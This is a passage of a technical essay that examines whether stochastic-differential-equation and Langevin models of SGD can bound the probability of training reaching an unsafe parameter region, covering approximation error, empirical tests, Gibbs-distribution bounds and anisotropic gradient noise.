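Li, Tai and E proved that the usual diffusion for SGD, with drift −∇J and noise covariance ηΣ(θ), is a weak approximation of order 1. Replacing J in the drift with $J + \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla J\|^2$ raises the order to 2. They assumed that SGD draws its minibatches independently and that each example's gradient changes at a bounded rate as the parameters move.

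One step of SGD matches the diffusion up to an error of order η², and the proof extends this comparison to $k$ steps. It uses hybrid runs that follow SGD for the first $j$ steps and the diffusion afterwards. Lowering $j$ from $k$ to 0, one step at a time, turns SGD into the diffusion. Each change adds an error of order η², and there are at most $T/\eta$ changes, so the total error is of order η.

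Li, Tai and E note that $C$ generally depends on $g$, on $T$, on the number of parameters and on how fast the gradients change, but they don't estimate these dependences tightly. The dependence on the horizon $T$ is the most worrying. Li, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Hessian-Aware Stochastic Differential Equation for Modelling SGD* that the error constant can grow exponentially with $T$, because the later dynamics can amplify an early discrepancy. For instance, on a hilltop with downward curvature 1, the distance between two nearby runs grows like $e^t$, or by a factor of about 10⁴³ over 100 units of diffusion time. If every example's loss is convex, nearby runs don't separate in this way, and the error stays bounded over time.

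The number of parameters may be less of a problem. *Stochastic Modified Equations for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Infinite-Dimensional Hilbert Spaces* (2026) gives a second-order result for infinitely many parameters, so under its assumptions a large $d$ doesn't by itself make the constant unusably large.

A first-order guarantee also gives little information about the noise. Ankirchner and Perko (2024) observe that gradient flow, the same equation without the random term, is also a first-order approximation of SGD. From a fixed starting point, gradient flow is in U at time $t$ with probability 0 or 1. The theorem gives the same first-order guarantee for gradient flow as for a diffusion that is in U with probability one in a million. *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) therefore treats it as unclear whether first-order diffusions are more accurate than gradient flow.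 When the noise covariance shrinks with η, *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) finds that the simplest valid model has no noise.

### Tests on trained networks

Practitioners use learning rates far larger than the theorem can justify, so whether the diffusion describes their runs is partly an empirical matter. Simulating it directly would take the full gradient and the noise covariance at a long series of tiny time steps. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, found a cheaper way. Their method, stochastic variance amplified gradient (SVAG), takes two independent minibatch gradients $g_k$ and $g_k'$ and steps by

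$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \frac{\eta}{l}\left[\frac{1+\sqrt{2l-1}}{2}\,g_k + \frac{1-\sqrt{2l-1}}{2}\,g'_k\right].$$

The two weights add to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged. Their squares add to $l$, so the noise covariance is $l$ times as large. Together, $l$ steps cover the same diffusion time as one SGD step, with the same drift and noise to leading order. At $l = 1$ the method is ordinary SGD. At $l = 32$ the weights are about 4.5 and −3.5. As $l$ grows with η held fixed, the method converges to the diffusion, with a weak error of order $1/l$. If the accuracy curves barely change as $l$ rises, the diffusion predicts SGD's accuracy well.

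The tests used PreResNet and VGG, two families of image-recognition networks, on three standard datasets of small labelled images. BatchNorm and GroupNorm are layers that rescale a network's internal signals.

| Data | Networks | Batch size | Diffusion against SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreResNet-32 and VGG-16, several normalizations | 128 | Close match |
| CIFAR-10 | PreResNet-32 with BatchNorm | 1,024 | Different |
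| CIFAR-100 | Wide PreResNet-32 and VGG-19 with BatchNorm | 128 | Close match |
| CIFAR-100 | The same two with GroupNorm | 128 | Different |
| SVHN | PreResNet-32 | 128 | Close match |
| SVHN | PreResNet-32 with GroupNorm | 1,024 | Different |

The failures at batch size 1,024 can be explained by a gradient term that the diffusion omits. In a fully normalized network, multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is always perpendicular to the weights and every gradient step makes them longer. Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, shrinks them, and at equilibrium the two effects balance. In SGD, the average increase in squared length per step is proportional to $\|\nabla J\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, but the diffusion includes only $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$. Li, Malladi and Arora prove that if the average squared gradient exceeds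 the total noise variance, SGD and the diffusion must differ at equilibrium by a factor of more than √2 in at least one of three quantities: the squared length of the weights, the squared gradient or the noise variance. A larger batch reduces the noise but doesn't remove the gradient term. From small-batch runs, they predicted that the approximation would break by batch size 1,024 on CIFAR-10, and it did.

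They also replaced the minibatch noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.3%, compared with 89.4% for SGD and 75.5% for full-gradient descent. Accuracy therefore depended on the covariance of the noise and hardly at all on the exact shape of its distribution.

These were fairly small image networks, and networks can have similar accuracy while differing in other ways. Later evidence is limited. *Unbiased and Sign Compression in Distributed Learning* (2025) reports that most papers modelling optimizers with such equations either have no experimental validation or test only artificial loss functions.

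Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, trained a small language model of 6.6 million parameters on WikiText-2 and launched 50 independent SGD runs from the same reference point. They tracked the variance of the parameters along the 20 directions of sharpest curvature at learning rates of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. The variance levelled off, as the diffusion predicts, but at a higher value, and the gap grew with the learning rate. A formula derived from the discrete steps, with one constant fitted at the lowest rate, was consistent with the data at all three rates.

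A one-dimensional bowl shows where the missing variance comes from. If the curvature is $a$ and the gradient noise has constant variance $s^2$, the long-run variances are

$$\text{SGD: } \frac{\eta s^2}{a(2-\eta a)}, \qquad \text{diffusion: } \frac{\eta s^2}{2a}.$$

At ηa = 0.1 the SGD variance is about 5% larger than the diffusion's, and at ηa = 1 it is twice as large. Ignashin and colleagues show that if the curvature also varies strongly between minibatches, SGD can diverge where the diffusion converges. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) found an error in the same direction when simulating the diffusion for a simplified type of network, with finer time steps giving a narrower final distribution.

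Li, Shen and colleagues account for SGD's finite steps by using the Hessian to adjust both the drift and the noise of the diffusion. In the bowl, an SGD step multiplies the average distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa, while the ordinary diffusion multiplies it by $e^{-\eta a}$. At ηa = 0.5, these factors are 0.5 and 0.61. For a quadratic loss with constant Gaussian noise, their model reproduces the distribution of SGD exactly if the noise and the Hessian share the same principal directions or the step is small enough.

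On a loss with two valleys and a learning rate of 0.999, SGD and the adjusted diffusion both left the first valley and ended near the better minimum. A diffusion with only its drift adjusted stayed in the first valley. This matters for safety because whether a run can enter or leave U depends on the same kind of crossing.

### Additive error

Suppose the diffusion is in U with probability $e^{-1000}$, or about 10⁻⁴³⁴, and the weak error is 10⁻³. The theorem then shows only that SGD is in U with probability at most about 10⁻³. This bound would be practically the same if the diffusion's probability were $e^{-20}$, so proving that it is as small as $e^{-1000}$ barely improves the guarantee for SGD.

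Lowering the learning rate doesn't fix the argument. With $C$ = 1, a first-order error of $e^{-1000}$ would require a learning rate of $e^{-1000}$. At η = 0.001, the same error would require an approximation of order about 145. Order 2 is the highest anyone has proved for a diffusion of this kind. Li, Shen and colleagues explain that higher orders are hard because, from the third power of η onward, matching SGD term by term imposes more conditions than the drift and the noise can satisfy.

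Even the figure of 10⁻³ is optimistic, because U isn't a legitimate test function. Its probability is the average of a function that equals 1 inside U and 0 outside, and this function jumps at the boundary. The usual repair is to take a smooth function that equals 1 on U and falls to 0 within a distance δ of it. If $U_\delta$ is U with a margin of width δ added all round, then

$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_k \in U) \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(\Theta_{\eta k} \in U_\delta) + C_\delta\,\eta.$$

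For a first-order approximation, $C_\delta$ can grow like 1/δ², because the smooth function needs steep slopes and sharp bends to fall to 0 within the margin δ. A wider margin keeps $C_\delta$ smaller but enlarges the region. If U is a ball in a billion dimensions, increasing its radius by one part in a million multiplies its volume by about $e^{1000}$. If the diffusion's density is roughly even around U, this increase in volume alone would cancel a probability of $e^{-1000}$.

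The barrier bound for a convex loss comes from averaging an exponential of the loss, and it would carry over to SGD if the diffusion's average were close to SGD's. But on a bowl-shaped loss this exponential grows faster than any polynomial, so the theorem excludes it as a test function. It does allow high powers of the distance from the minimum, though each has its own unknown constant, and they do not remove the additive error.

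In the one-dimensional bowl with Gaussian gradient noise, this is mostly a weakness of the proof. At ηa = 0.1, the long-run probabilities of any given region under SGD and the diffusion differ by at most about 1.3 percentage points. If a region is so far out that its probability under the diffusion is roughly $e^{-1000}$, its probability under SGD is roughly $e^{-950}$, which is $e^{50}$ times as large but still negligible. SGD is therefore safe here, although the weak approximation theorem can't prove it.

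A training algorithm can have a small weak error relative to the diffusion and still be dangerous. Suppose an algorithm follows the diffusion exactly, except that one run in a thousand jumps into U and stays there. The average of any test function with values between 0 and 1 changes by at most 0.001, so a weak error bound of that size can't rule out the algorithm. Ruling out this behavior in SGD requires specific knowledge of SGD, such as a limit on the size of its gradients or on how often extreme ones occur.

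Experiments have the same limitation. If 50 training runs all avoid U, the true probability of reaching it could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The number of runs also limits simulations of the weak error. In *Stochastic Modified Equations for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Infinite-Dimensional Hilbert Spaces*, the predicted second-order convergence should be visible only until the random error from averaging over a limited number of runs exceeds the weak error.

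### Oberman's discrete-time bound

Oberman has a bound for discrete steps that avoids the additive error. The Cauchy–Schwarz step in his continuous-time proof doesn't need time to be continuous. It works for any distribution ν that has a density relative to the Gibbs distribution π, and gives for every region U

$$|\nu(U) - \pi(U)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2(\nu\,\|\,\pi)\;\pi(U)\,(1-\pi(U))}.$$

The error now contains a factor of $\sqrt{\pi(U)}$, so if $\pi(U) = e^{-1000}$ and χ² = 1, then ν(U) is at most about $e^{-500}$. The bound is this small because the chi-squared divergence averages the square of the density ratio ν/π. An algorithm that put a thousandth of its runs into a region with Gibbs probability $e^{-1000}$ would have a χ² of at least about $10^{-6}e^{1000}$.

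Oberman applies the lemma to Langevin Monte Carlo, which is SGLD with the exact gradient instead of a minibatch gradient. If $\nu_k$ is the distribution after $k$ steps and its χ² divergence from π is at most $\varepsilon_k^2$, the corollary gives $\nu_k(U) \le \pi(U) + \varepsilon_k\sqrt{\pi(U)}$. For a strongly convex loss and a step size η of at most order 1/L, existing theorems show that the divergence shrinks geometrically, at a rate of order mη per step, until it reaches a floor. The floor exists because the chain's stationary distribution differs slightly from π when the step size is finite, and it disappears as η goes to zero.

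How high the floor is depends strongly on the number of parameters. In a round bowl of curvature $a$, Langevin Monte Carlo has the same excess variance as SGD in the earlier example, a relative excess of about ηa/2 in every direction. Multiplying over $d$ independent directions gives

$$\log(1+\chi^2) \;\approx\; \frac{d\,(\eta a)^2}{8}.$$

With a billion parameters and ηa = 0.01, this is about 12,600, so the corollary gives a nontrivial bound only for regions with $\pi(U)$ below about $e^{-12,600}$. The high-noise form of Oberman's bound can give probabilities around $e^{-500,000,000}$, far below this threshold. But for a region with $\pi(U) = e^{-1000}$, the corollary is useless unless ηa is below about 0.0028. The Metropolis-adjusted version of the algorithm, which accepts or rejects each step to keep π exactly stationary, has no such threshold, and Oberman notes that his bound with no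 burn-in also holds for it. That bound fails for plain Langevin Monte Carlo.

The corollary doesn't apply to minibatch SGD in the most common case, a run from fixed weights on a finite dataset. With a billion training sequences and batches of 1,000, each step has about $e^{14,800}$ possible minibatches, so after $k$ steps the parameters can be at no more than $e^{14,800k}$ points. Because this set is finite, it has Gibbs probability zero, yet SGD's parameters are in it with probability one. SGD's distribution therefore has no density relative to π, its χ² is infinite, and the lemma doesn't apply. Langevin Monte Carlo avoids this problem because its Gaussian noise spreads the distribution over the whole space in a single step.

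A random initialization smooths out the points, but this makes little difference in a round bowl. Suppose every minibatch loss has the same curvature a, with ηa = 0.01, and the minibatches differ only in where their minima lie. Each step shrinks distances by 1% in a billion directions, which shrinks volumes by a factor of about $e^{10,000,000}$. The choice of minibatch creates at most $e^{14,800}$ shifted copies of the shrunken distribution, far too few to refill the lost volume. So χ² grows by a factor of roughly $e^{10,000,000}$ at every step instead of falling.

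The example shows that SGD and the Gibbs distribution can give nearly the same averages of smooth functions while their χ² divergence is as large as possible. It does not show that SGD is likely to enter U, because a realistic unsafe region is not a special collection of isolated points, and the finite set could miss it completely. A rare-event bound needs either a proof about SGD itself or a modified algorithm with enough added noise for its distribution to have a density.

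### Learning-rate schedules

Developers usually raise the learning rate at the start of a run and lower it later, so training has no single Gibbs distribution to approach. The diffusion can still account for the changing rate. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) defines time as the running total of the learning rates and changes the equation only by letting the η in its noise term follow the schedule.

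The evidence for this version is good for averages. Li, Malladi and Arora found that the diffusion followed SGD closely on CIFAR-10 under both a cosine schedule and one that rose and fell twice. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) compared a quadratic model's final loss from exact calculation, simulation and the diffusion, and the three values were almost identical.

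The stationary argument is much less robust to changes in the learning rate. Suppose a run has reached equilibrium in a round bowl and the developer divides the learning rate by ten, a common practice. The matched σ² falls tenfold, and so does the variance of the new Gibbs distribution. The run's variance is now ten times the target, and χ² is infinite whenever that ratio is at least two, so Oberman's trajectory bounds no longer apply. The ratio takes about 1.1/$m$ units of diffusion time to fall below two, and each unit now takes ten times as many steps.

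Smooth schedules have a related problem, because each step covers less diffusion time as the learning rate falls. If η falls linearly from 0.001 to zero over 10,000 steps, those steps cover 5 units of time. A direction with curvature well below 0.2 barely adjusts in that time, so its final spread mostly reflects the earlier, noisier phase. The share of runs in each basin also stops changing once the noise is too weak to carry runs over a barrier. A Gibbs factor of $e^{-1000}$ at the final noise level would be $e^{-100}$ at ten times that level, and the higher level may be the relevant one if crossings stopped there.

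For a convex loss, decaying the step size can still help. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien (2024), in *Stochastic Differential Equations Models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent*, study the diffusion for linear regression when no solution fits all the data. If the step size falls like $t^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the mean squared distance from the best solution is at most a constant times $t^{-(\alpha-1)}$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of being in an unsafe region at distance $r$ or more from that solution is then at most the same constant times $t^{-(\alpha-1)}/r^2$. This guarantee needs no stationary distribution, but the bound falls as a power of time instead of exponentially in the number of parameters.

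### Perfect fits, flat directions and single-pass training

Even at a constant learning rate, there may be no single stationary distribution. When a linear model has enough parameters to fit every example, the gradient noise vanishes at every perfect solution, so any distribution over perfect solutions is stationary. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien prove that for small enough steps the diffusion converges to the perfect solution nearest its starting point. If that solution is in the unsafe set U, the diffusion converges to it every time, however small U is. When no perfect fit exists, the stationary distribution is unique, but its tails are heavier than Gaussian.

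Directions with almost no curvature are also a problem. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, Ignashin and colleagues found that the variance in nearly flat directions kept growing for as long as they measured it. Their theory predicts that this variance grows in proportion to the number of steps, as in free Brownian motion. Such a run may be in equilibrium in sharp directions but far from it in flat ones. If moving along a flat direction can turn a safe model into an unsafe one, the Gibbs probability of U doesn't indicate how likely a run of ordinary length is to end in U.

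In single-pass training, SGD uses each example only once, and language-model pretraining often comes close to this. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien explain that with fresh examples the drift follows the gradient of the population loss, which is the average loss over the distribution that the data come from. Once SGD has taken a number of steps comparable to the size of the dataset and starts repeating examples, it follows the training loss instead. For a single pass, the energy gap should therefore be a gap in population loss. This helps when a model fails on inputs that the distribution produces but the dataset happened to miss, though not when the failure depends on a trigger that the distribution never produces.

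The assumption of independent draws also suits a single pass over the data better than repeated passes. *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* covers single-pass sampling and sampling with replacement, but notes that in practice SGD always samples without replacement. If the parameters hardly move during a complete pass without replacement, the deviations from the training gradient add up to zero, so the noise at each step depends on the earlier steps. Li, Malladi and Arora compared the sampling methods and saw little effect on accuracy.

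Making only a single pass through the data caps training time. A billion sequences in batches of 1,000 last for a million steps, or 10,000 units of diffusion time at η = 0.01. Even the short burn-in of about 29/$m$ for a billion-parameter bowl fits within that time only if $m$ is at least 0.0029. A developer who trains for longer has to collect more data or reuse the old data. With reuse, the relevant loss is again the training loss, and any unsafe models that fit the training set perfectly are again a concern.

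## Gradient noise that differs by direction

Oberman's equilibrium bounds use a single noise level σ² for every direction in parameter space, and Oberman says he does not address how this differs from minibatch noise. The difference is large, because minibatch noise tends to be strongest in the directions where the loss rises most steeply. SGD can therefore cross some loss barriers far more easily than Langevin dynamics would.

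### Why the noise is unequal

Linear regression shows where the inequality comes from. If example $n$ has input $x_n$ and the model's error on it is $r_n$, the gradient of the squared error $\frac12 r_n^2$ is $r_n x_n$. Each example therefore pushes the parameters only along its own input. For a batch of one,

$$\Sigma(\theta) = \frac1N\sum_{n} r_n(\theta)^2\, x_n x_n^\top - \nabla J(\theta)\,\nabla J(\theta)^\top.$$

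Gradient noise is large in directions where the inputs vary a lot. The errors $r_n$ depend on θ, so the noise changes during training, and it vanishes where the model fits every example.

Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien stress that this noise never leaves the space spanned by the inputs. With 100 examples and 200 parameters, at least 100 directions get neither noise nor gradient, so SGD never moves along them, whereas Langevin dynamics would move randomly along them indefinitely.

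In a neural network, the noise covariance has rank at most $N-1$, because it comes from $N$ gradients whose deviations from their mean add up to zero. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, measured a rank between 0.3% and 2% of the number of parameters in small image classifiers, counting only eigenvalues above numerical precision.

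How much the noise changes during training depends on the run. Chaudhari and Soatto found that the noise covariance had almost the same eigenvalues after 20%, 40% and 100% of training, and concluded that it is roughly constant. That conclusion can't hold close to a perfect fit. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) discusses a linear regression where a model with constant noise keeps a positive variance forever, unlike SGD.

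### How closely the noise follows the curvature

Many analyses assume that Σ is proportional to the Hessian H. The usual justification is an identity from statistics. If the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct label, and the model's probabilities equal the true ones, then the average of $\nabla\ell_n\nabla\ell_n^\top$ over the data distribution equals the Hessian of the average loss. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses this identity to argue that, late in training, Σ is close to H up to a factor that depends on the batch size.

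Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) point out a gap in this argument in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*. Each training example has one fixed label, so matching the "true" probabilities means giving every correct label a probability of 1. An ordinary classifier can do this only with infinitely large weights. They also observe that Σ and H have different units. Doubling the loss doubles H but quadruples Σ, so the constant $c$ in Σ = cH must have units of loss. In the regression example, if all the errors have size about $s$ and the mean gradient is small, $c$ is about $s^2$ and shrinks as the fit improves.

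Zhang and colleagues measured how noise variance relates to curvature in one layer of about 2,500 weights in each of their small fully connected and convolutional networks. They fitted a power law, noise variance ∝ λ^γ, where λ is the curvature along an eigenvector of the Hessian. If the variance were proportional to the curvature, γ would be 1. The ranges below cover versions of each task with 3, 6 and 10 classes.

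| Data | Network | γ, squared error | γ, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Fully connected | 0.96–1.07 | 1.14–1.22 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 0.98–1.03 | 1.31–1.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 1.00–1.12 | 1.27–1.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 1.00–1.04 | 1.08–1.10 |

Proportionality holds well for squared error but fails for cross-entropy, the negative log-probability loss that the statistical argument assumed and that language models train on. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by showing that the noise variance follows the average *square* of each example's curvature, while the Hessian is the plain average. Under cross-entropy, the examples with the most curvature also align best with the directions of highest overall curvature, and squaring gives those examples extra weight. Their theory puts γ between 1 and 2 near a minimum.

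The directions of Σ and H agree better than their sizes. If Σ and H shared all their eigenvectors, the noise along different Hessian eigenvectors would be uncorrelated. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the average correlation among the top 100 directions was about 0.07, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation of the noise.

Other work supports the general pattern:

- *Adaptive Inertia* (2020) found the covariance approximately proportional to the Hessian, and inversely proportional to the batch size, even far from any point of zero gradient.
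- *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* proves, for the model it studies, that noise variance and curvature are proportional in every direction up to constants.
- *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier evidence came only from simple architectures. It derives a positive correlation for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, and finds it in several layers of a trained one.

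The relation fails at saddle points because the Hessian has negative eigenvalues there and a variance can't be negative. *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II* (2021) makes this objection and adds that even near a global minimum, where the Hessian identifies the important directions, it doesn't capture the fact that the noise vanishes.

### The stationary spread near a minimum

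Near a minimum with Hessian H, measure θ from the minimum and treat Σ as constant. The SGD diffusion is then

$$d\theta = -H\theta\,dt + (\eta\Sigma)^{1/2}\,dW.$$

Let $S$ be the covariance of θ over many runs. In a short time $dt$ the pull toward the minimum changes $S$ by $-(HS+SH)\,dt$, and the noise adds $\eta\Sigma\,dt$. At equilibrium these cancel:

$$HS + SH = \eta\Sigma.$$

Along the eigenvectors of H, with curvatures $\lambda_i$, the solution is $S_{ij} = \eta\Sigma_{ij}/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$.

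For Langevin dynamics, ηΣ is σ² times the identity, so the variance along a direction of curvature λ is σ²/(2λ), and the parameters vary less in steep directions than in flat ones. If Σ = cH, the curvature cancels and the variance is ηc/2 in every direction. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien also find equal variance in every direction for linear regression when the errors settle near a constant level.

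This changes how well an energy gap protects against U. Reaching an excess loss of Δ along a direction of curvature λ takes a displacement of $\sqrt{2\Delta/\lambda}$. Under the equal-spread distribution the density there is lower than at the minimum by a factor of

$$e^{-2\Delta/(\eta c\lambda)}, \qquad\text{compared with } e^{-2\Delta/\sigma^2} \text{ for Langevin dynamics.}$$

If a loss has only two directions, with curvatures 100 and 0.01, and η = 0.001, c = 1 and Δ = 0.5, then averaging the noise over them gives σ² ≈ 0.05.

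| | λ = 100 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement needed to reach Δ | 0.1 | 10 |
| Standard deviation, Langevin | 0.016 | 1.6 |
| Standard deviation, SGD diffusion | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Exponent, Langevin | 20 | 20 |
| Exponent, SGD diffusion | 10 | 100,000 |

If U lies beyond the barrier in the steep direction, its equilibrium probability under SGD is about 30,000 times what the Langevin model predicts. If U lies in the flat direction instead, SGD starting from the minimum would practically never reach it. But a run that starts in U would take a long time to leave, because shrinking its displacement by a factor of $e$ takes about 100,000 steps in this example.

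The error grows with the number of flat directions, because they lower the average noise. In a network of 11,330 parameters, Zhu and colleagues found that the 140th largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 1% of the largest, so the average curvature was at most about 2.2% of the maximum. If the noise were proportional to curvature, the averaged σ² would understate the noise in the steepest direction by a factor of at least 45, and a Gibbs factor calculated from that average as $e^{-1000}$ would really be about $e^{-22}$. With γ = 1.5, the exponent becomes $2\Delta/(\eta c\lambda^{1.5})$, which falls even faster as the curvature rises.

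Steep directions may also be the dangerous ones, since adversarial fine-tuning moves almost along them, as Chen and colleagues found.

Finite steps make the problem slightly worse. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) finds that fluctuations are equal in all directions when the learning rate is small, but larger in steep directions when it is not small. For Σ = cH, the variance is ηc/(2 − ηλ). This exceeds the diffusion's variance by the same proportion as in the one-dimensional bowl discussed earlier.

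At least for a quadratic loss with constant Gaussian noise, we can fix this by setting σ² to the noise variance in the noisiest direction instead of the average. The matching Langevin process then spreads at least as widely as SGD in every direction, so its probability of an excess loss above Δ is an upper bound on SGD's. In the two-direction example, this gives the correct exponent of 10. The larger σ² is a drawback in high dimension, because the barrier argument gives a useful bound only when the energy gap exceeds roughly dσ²/4. With Zhu and colleagues' spectrum, that threshold would be at least 45 times higher.

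### Leaving a sharp basin

Unequal noise also affects how long a run stays in a basin. When a run is exactly at a minimum, the gradient is zero and the average loss initially rises at a rate of $\frac{\eta}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)$. For a given total variance, this rate is highest when the noise is concentrated in the steep directions. Noise that is equal in all directions gives only $\frac{\eta}{2}\operatorname{tr}H\,\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/d$.

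Zhu and colleagues tested the effect on a set of 1,000 correctly labelled clothing images and 200 with random labels. They ran full-gradient descent for 3,000 steps until the network fitted every label, which left it in a sharp minimum that performed poorly on new images. They then continued training with different kinds of noise, in most cases matching the total variance to SGD's. SGD escaped to flatter minima, and so did gradient descent with noise aligned to the steepest Hessian directions. The network stayed trapped when the noise was equal in all directions, and also when the noise kept each parameter's variance but dropped the correlations between parameters. This suggests that the parameters' individual variances aren't enough to predict an escape.

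SGD leaves sharp basins sooner than the averaged Langevin model predicts, whether they are safe or unsafe. Escape becomes much harder as training goes on. In the same experiment, tr(HΣ) ended up about ten million times smaller than at the start of the SGD phase, so a late run may stay in whichever basin it has reached.

### Circulating currents

Langevin dynamics at equilibrium is reversible, meaning that a recording of it looks statistically the same played backwards. The SGD diffusion need not be. For the quadratic loss, the average velocity of the runs passing through a point θ at equilibrium is

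$$v(\theta) = \tfrac12\,(SH - HS)\,S^{-1}\theta.$$

This flow follows the contours of the stationary density, carrying runs around the minimum without changing how many are at any point. It is zero exactly when S and H commute, which happens when Σ and H share their eigenvectors.

Chaudhari and Soatto derive a circulating force of this kind for general losses, under an assumption from thermodynamics. They prove that the stationary density follows the training loss only if the noise is equal in all directions. Otherwise the density follows a different function, whose low points need not be minima of the loss, and the mismatch between the two functions grows with η/B.

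The claim that unequal noise always produces circulation is too strong. When the noise covariance Σ equals cH, where H is the Hessian, the noise is very unequal but there is no circulation. The stationary density still isn't the Gibbs density, so reversibility alone doesn't make the loss-based estimate correct. Since Zhang and colleagues found that Σ and H approximately commute, the currents in steep directions may be modest.

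The currents are also hard to see in a single run. With curvatures 3 and 1, noise variances ηΣ of 2 in both directions and a covariance of 1 between them, the average flow takes about 13 units of diffusion time to complete one loop, while the correlation between a run's current and earlier positions decays in about one unit.

Chaudhari and Soatto looked for loops by training a small network on shrunken MNIST digits for 100,000 epochs and analysing the frequencies in its parameters' movements. They found slow, correlated motion that didn't look like Brownian motion. But the full gradient shrank by a factor of about three over the run, so slow drift toward equilibrium could explain some of this motion. Their most striking example, in which the parameters circle a saddle point, uses a hand-built force field that isn't the gradient of any loss.

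Oberman's relaxation argument still works with circulation. His proof tracks the mean squared distance between the density ratio and 1, and a flow that preserves the stationary distribution doesn't itself change that distance. The bound therefore holds for the SGD diffusion if it uses SGD's own stationary distribution and a suitable Poincaré inequality, which requires noise in every direction. His faster rates for particular regions would need new proofs, because he calculates them from the eigenfunctions of a reversible process.

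### A ceiling that holds for any Markov chain

Oberman's ceiling, the bound with no burn-in, needs even less. Let μ be a stationary distribution of any Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its current state. Write $P(\theta,A)$ for the probability that one step from θ lands in the set $A$. Suppose the distribution after $k$ steps satisfies $\nu_k(A)\le M\mu(A)$ for every set $A$. Then

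$$\nu_{k+1}(A)=\int P(\theta,A)\,\nu_k(d\theta)\;\le\; M\int P(\theta,A)\,\mu(d\theta)=M\mu(A).$$

If the inequality holds at the start, it holds at every later step, and in particular $\nu_k(U)\le M\mu(U)$. The proof doesn't assume small steps, Gaussian noise, equal noise in every direction, reversibility or convexity. It covers SGD itself with a constant learning rate and independently drawn minibatches. For sampling without replacement, the state also has to include the examples not yet used in the current pass.

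Oberman's version of the ceiling fails for Langevin Monte Carlo because that algorithm doesn't preserve the Gibbs distribution, but the ceiling holds relative to the algorithm's own stationary distribution.

A finite $M$ is easy to get if training is already at equilibrium. Suppose a developer draws a checkpoint from μ, keeps it only if it passes a test that half of such checkpoints pass, and then continues training with the same data and settings. Then $M = 2$, and the probability of U never exceeds 2μ(U). A single fixed checkpoint normally has an infinite $M$. A random Gaussian initialization can also have an infinite $M$ if SGD's stationary distribution concentrates on a set of zero volume, as in the round-bowl example from the discussion of discrete steps.

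### Why the loss no longer determines μ(U)

The ceiling is useful only if μ(U) is small, and for SGD we can't establish that from the loss J alone. For any dataset, we can add a linear term $a_n^\top\theta$ to the loss of each example $n$, choosing the vectors $a_n$ to sum to zero. This leaves J and the Gibbs distribution unchanged at every θ, but it changes the gradient noise and therefore SGD's stationary distribution.

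The same total noise can be distributed across directions in very different ways. If all of it points in one direction, the noise there is $d$ times the average, and the exponent protecting a region in that direction falls from 2Δ/σ² to 2Δ/(dσ²), a factor of a billion for a model with a billion parameters. Real noise is less concentrated than this, but a theorem that uses only J and the average noise can't exclude the case.

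Noise that changes with θ can also favour some models over others of equal loss. With a single parameter, the stationary density of the SGD diffusion is

$$\mu(\theta)\;\propto\;\frac{1}{\Sigma(\theta)}\exp\!\Big(-\int^{\theta}\frac{2J'(u)}{\eta\,\Sigma(u)}\,du\Big).$$

Where J is flat, the density is inversely proportional to the noise variance. Runs therefore spend a hundred times longer per unit length in a stretch where the variance is a hundred times smaller, even though the Gibbs distribution has the same density in both stretches.

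If the noise falls to zero, runs can stop. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* reports experiments on toy losses with one or two parameters. In one experiment, both the gradient and the noise vanished along a line of minima. Runs stopped near the line and stayed spread out along it, though no barrier separated them from the flattest point, where the Bayesian posterior was concentrating.

This weakens one argument Oberman makes for Langevin training. He points out that the path of Langevin training depends on the data only through J, and concludes that training can't steer toward a hidden objective that the procedure never receives. SGD's path depends on the gradient of each example. Those gradients are the only inputs, so SGD still doesn't receive the hidden objective, but J no longer describes everything that training favours.

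### Unequal curvature and the factor κ^(d/2)

Oberman lets curvature differ between directions but keeps the noise equal. When curvature is also equal, his upper bound on the probability of U is the fraction of directions that U covers. Unequal curvature multiplies this bound by up to $\kappa^{d/2}$, where κ is the condition number. To get this factor, he divides the largest standard deviation by the standard deviation in each direction and multiplies the ratios together. At equilibrium each ratio is at most √κ, and Oberman shows that this holds throughout training if the starting variance lies between the smallest and largest equilibrium variances. The factor stays small only if κ exceeds 1 by no more than about 1/d.

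Unequal noise can cause the same stretching even when the curvature is equal in every direction. In a perfectly round bowl, κ = 1 and Oberman's factor is 1. But if half the directions have nine times the noise variance of the rest, the standard deviations differ by a factor of three, and the limit weakens by a factor of $3^{d/2}$.

The two kinds of inequality can also cancel. With Σ = cH, SGD's equilibrium distribution is round however stretched the bowl is, and the factor disappears. If the noise variance follows λ^γ instead, the equilibrium variance is proportional to λ^(γ−1), and the factor is at most

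$$\kappa^{|\gamma-1|\,d/2}.$$

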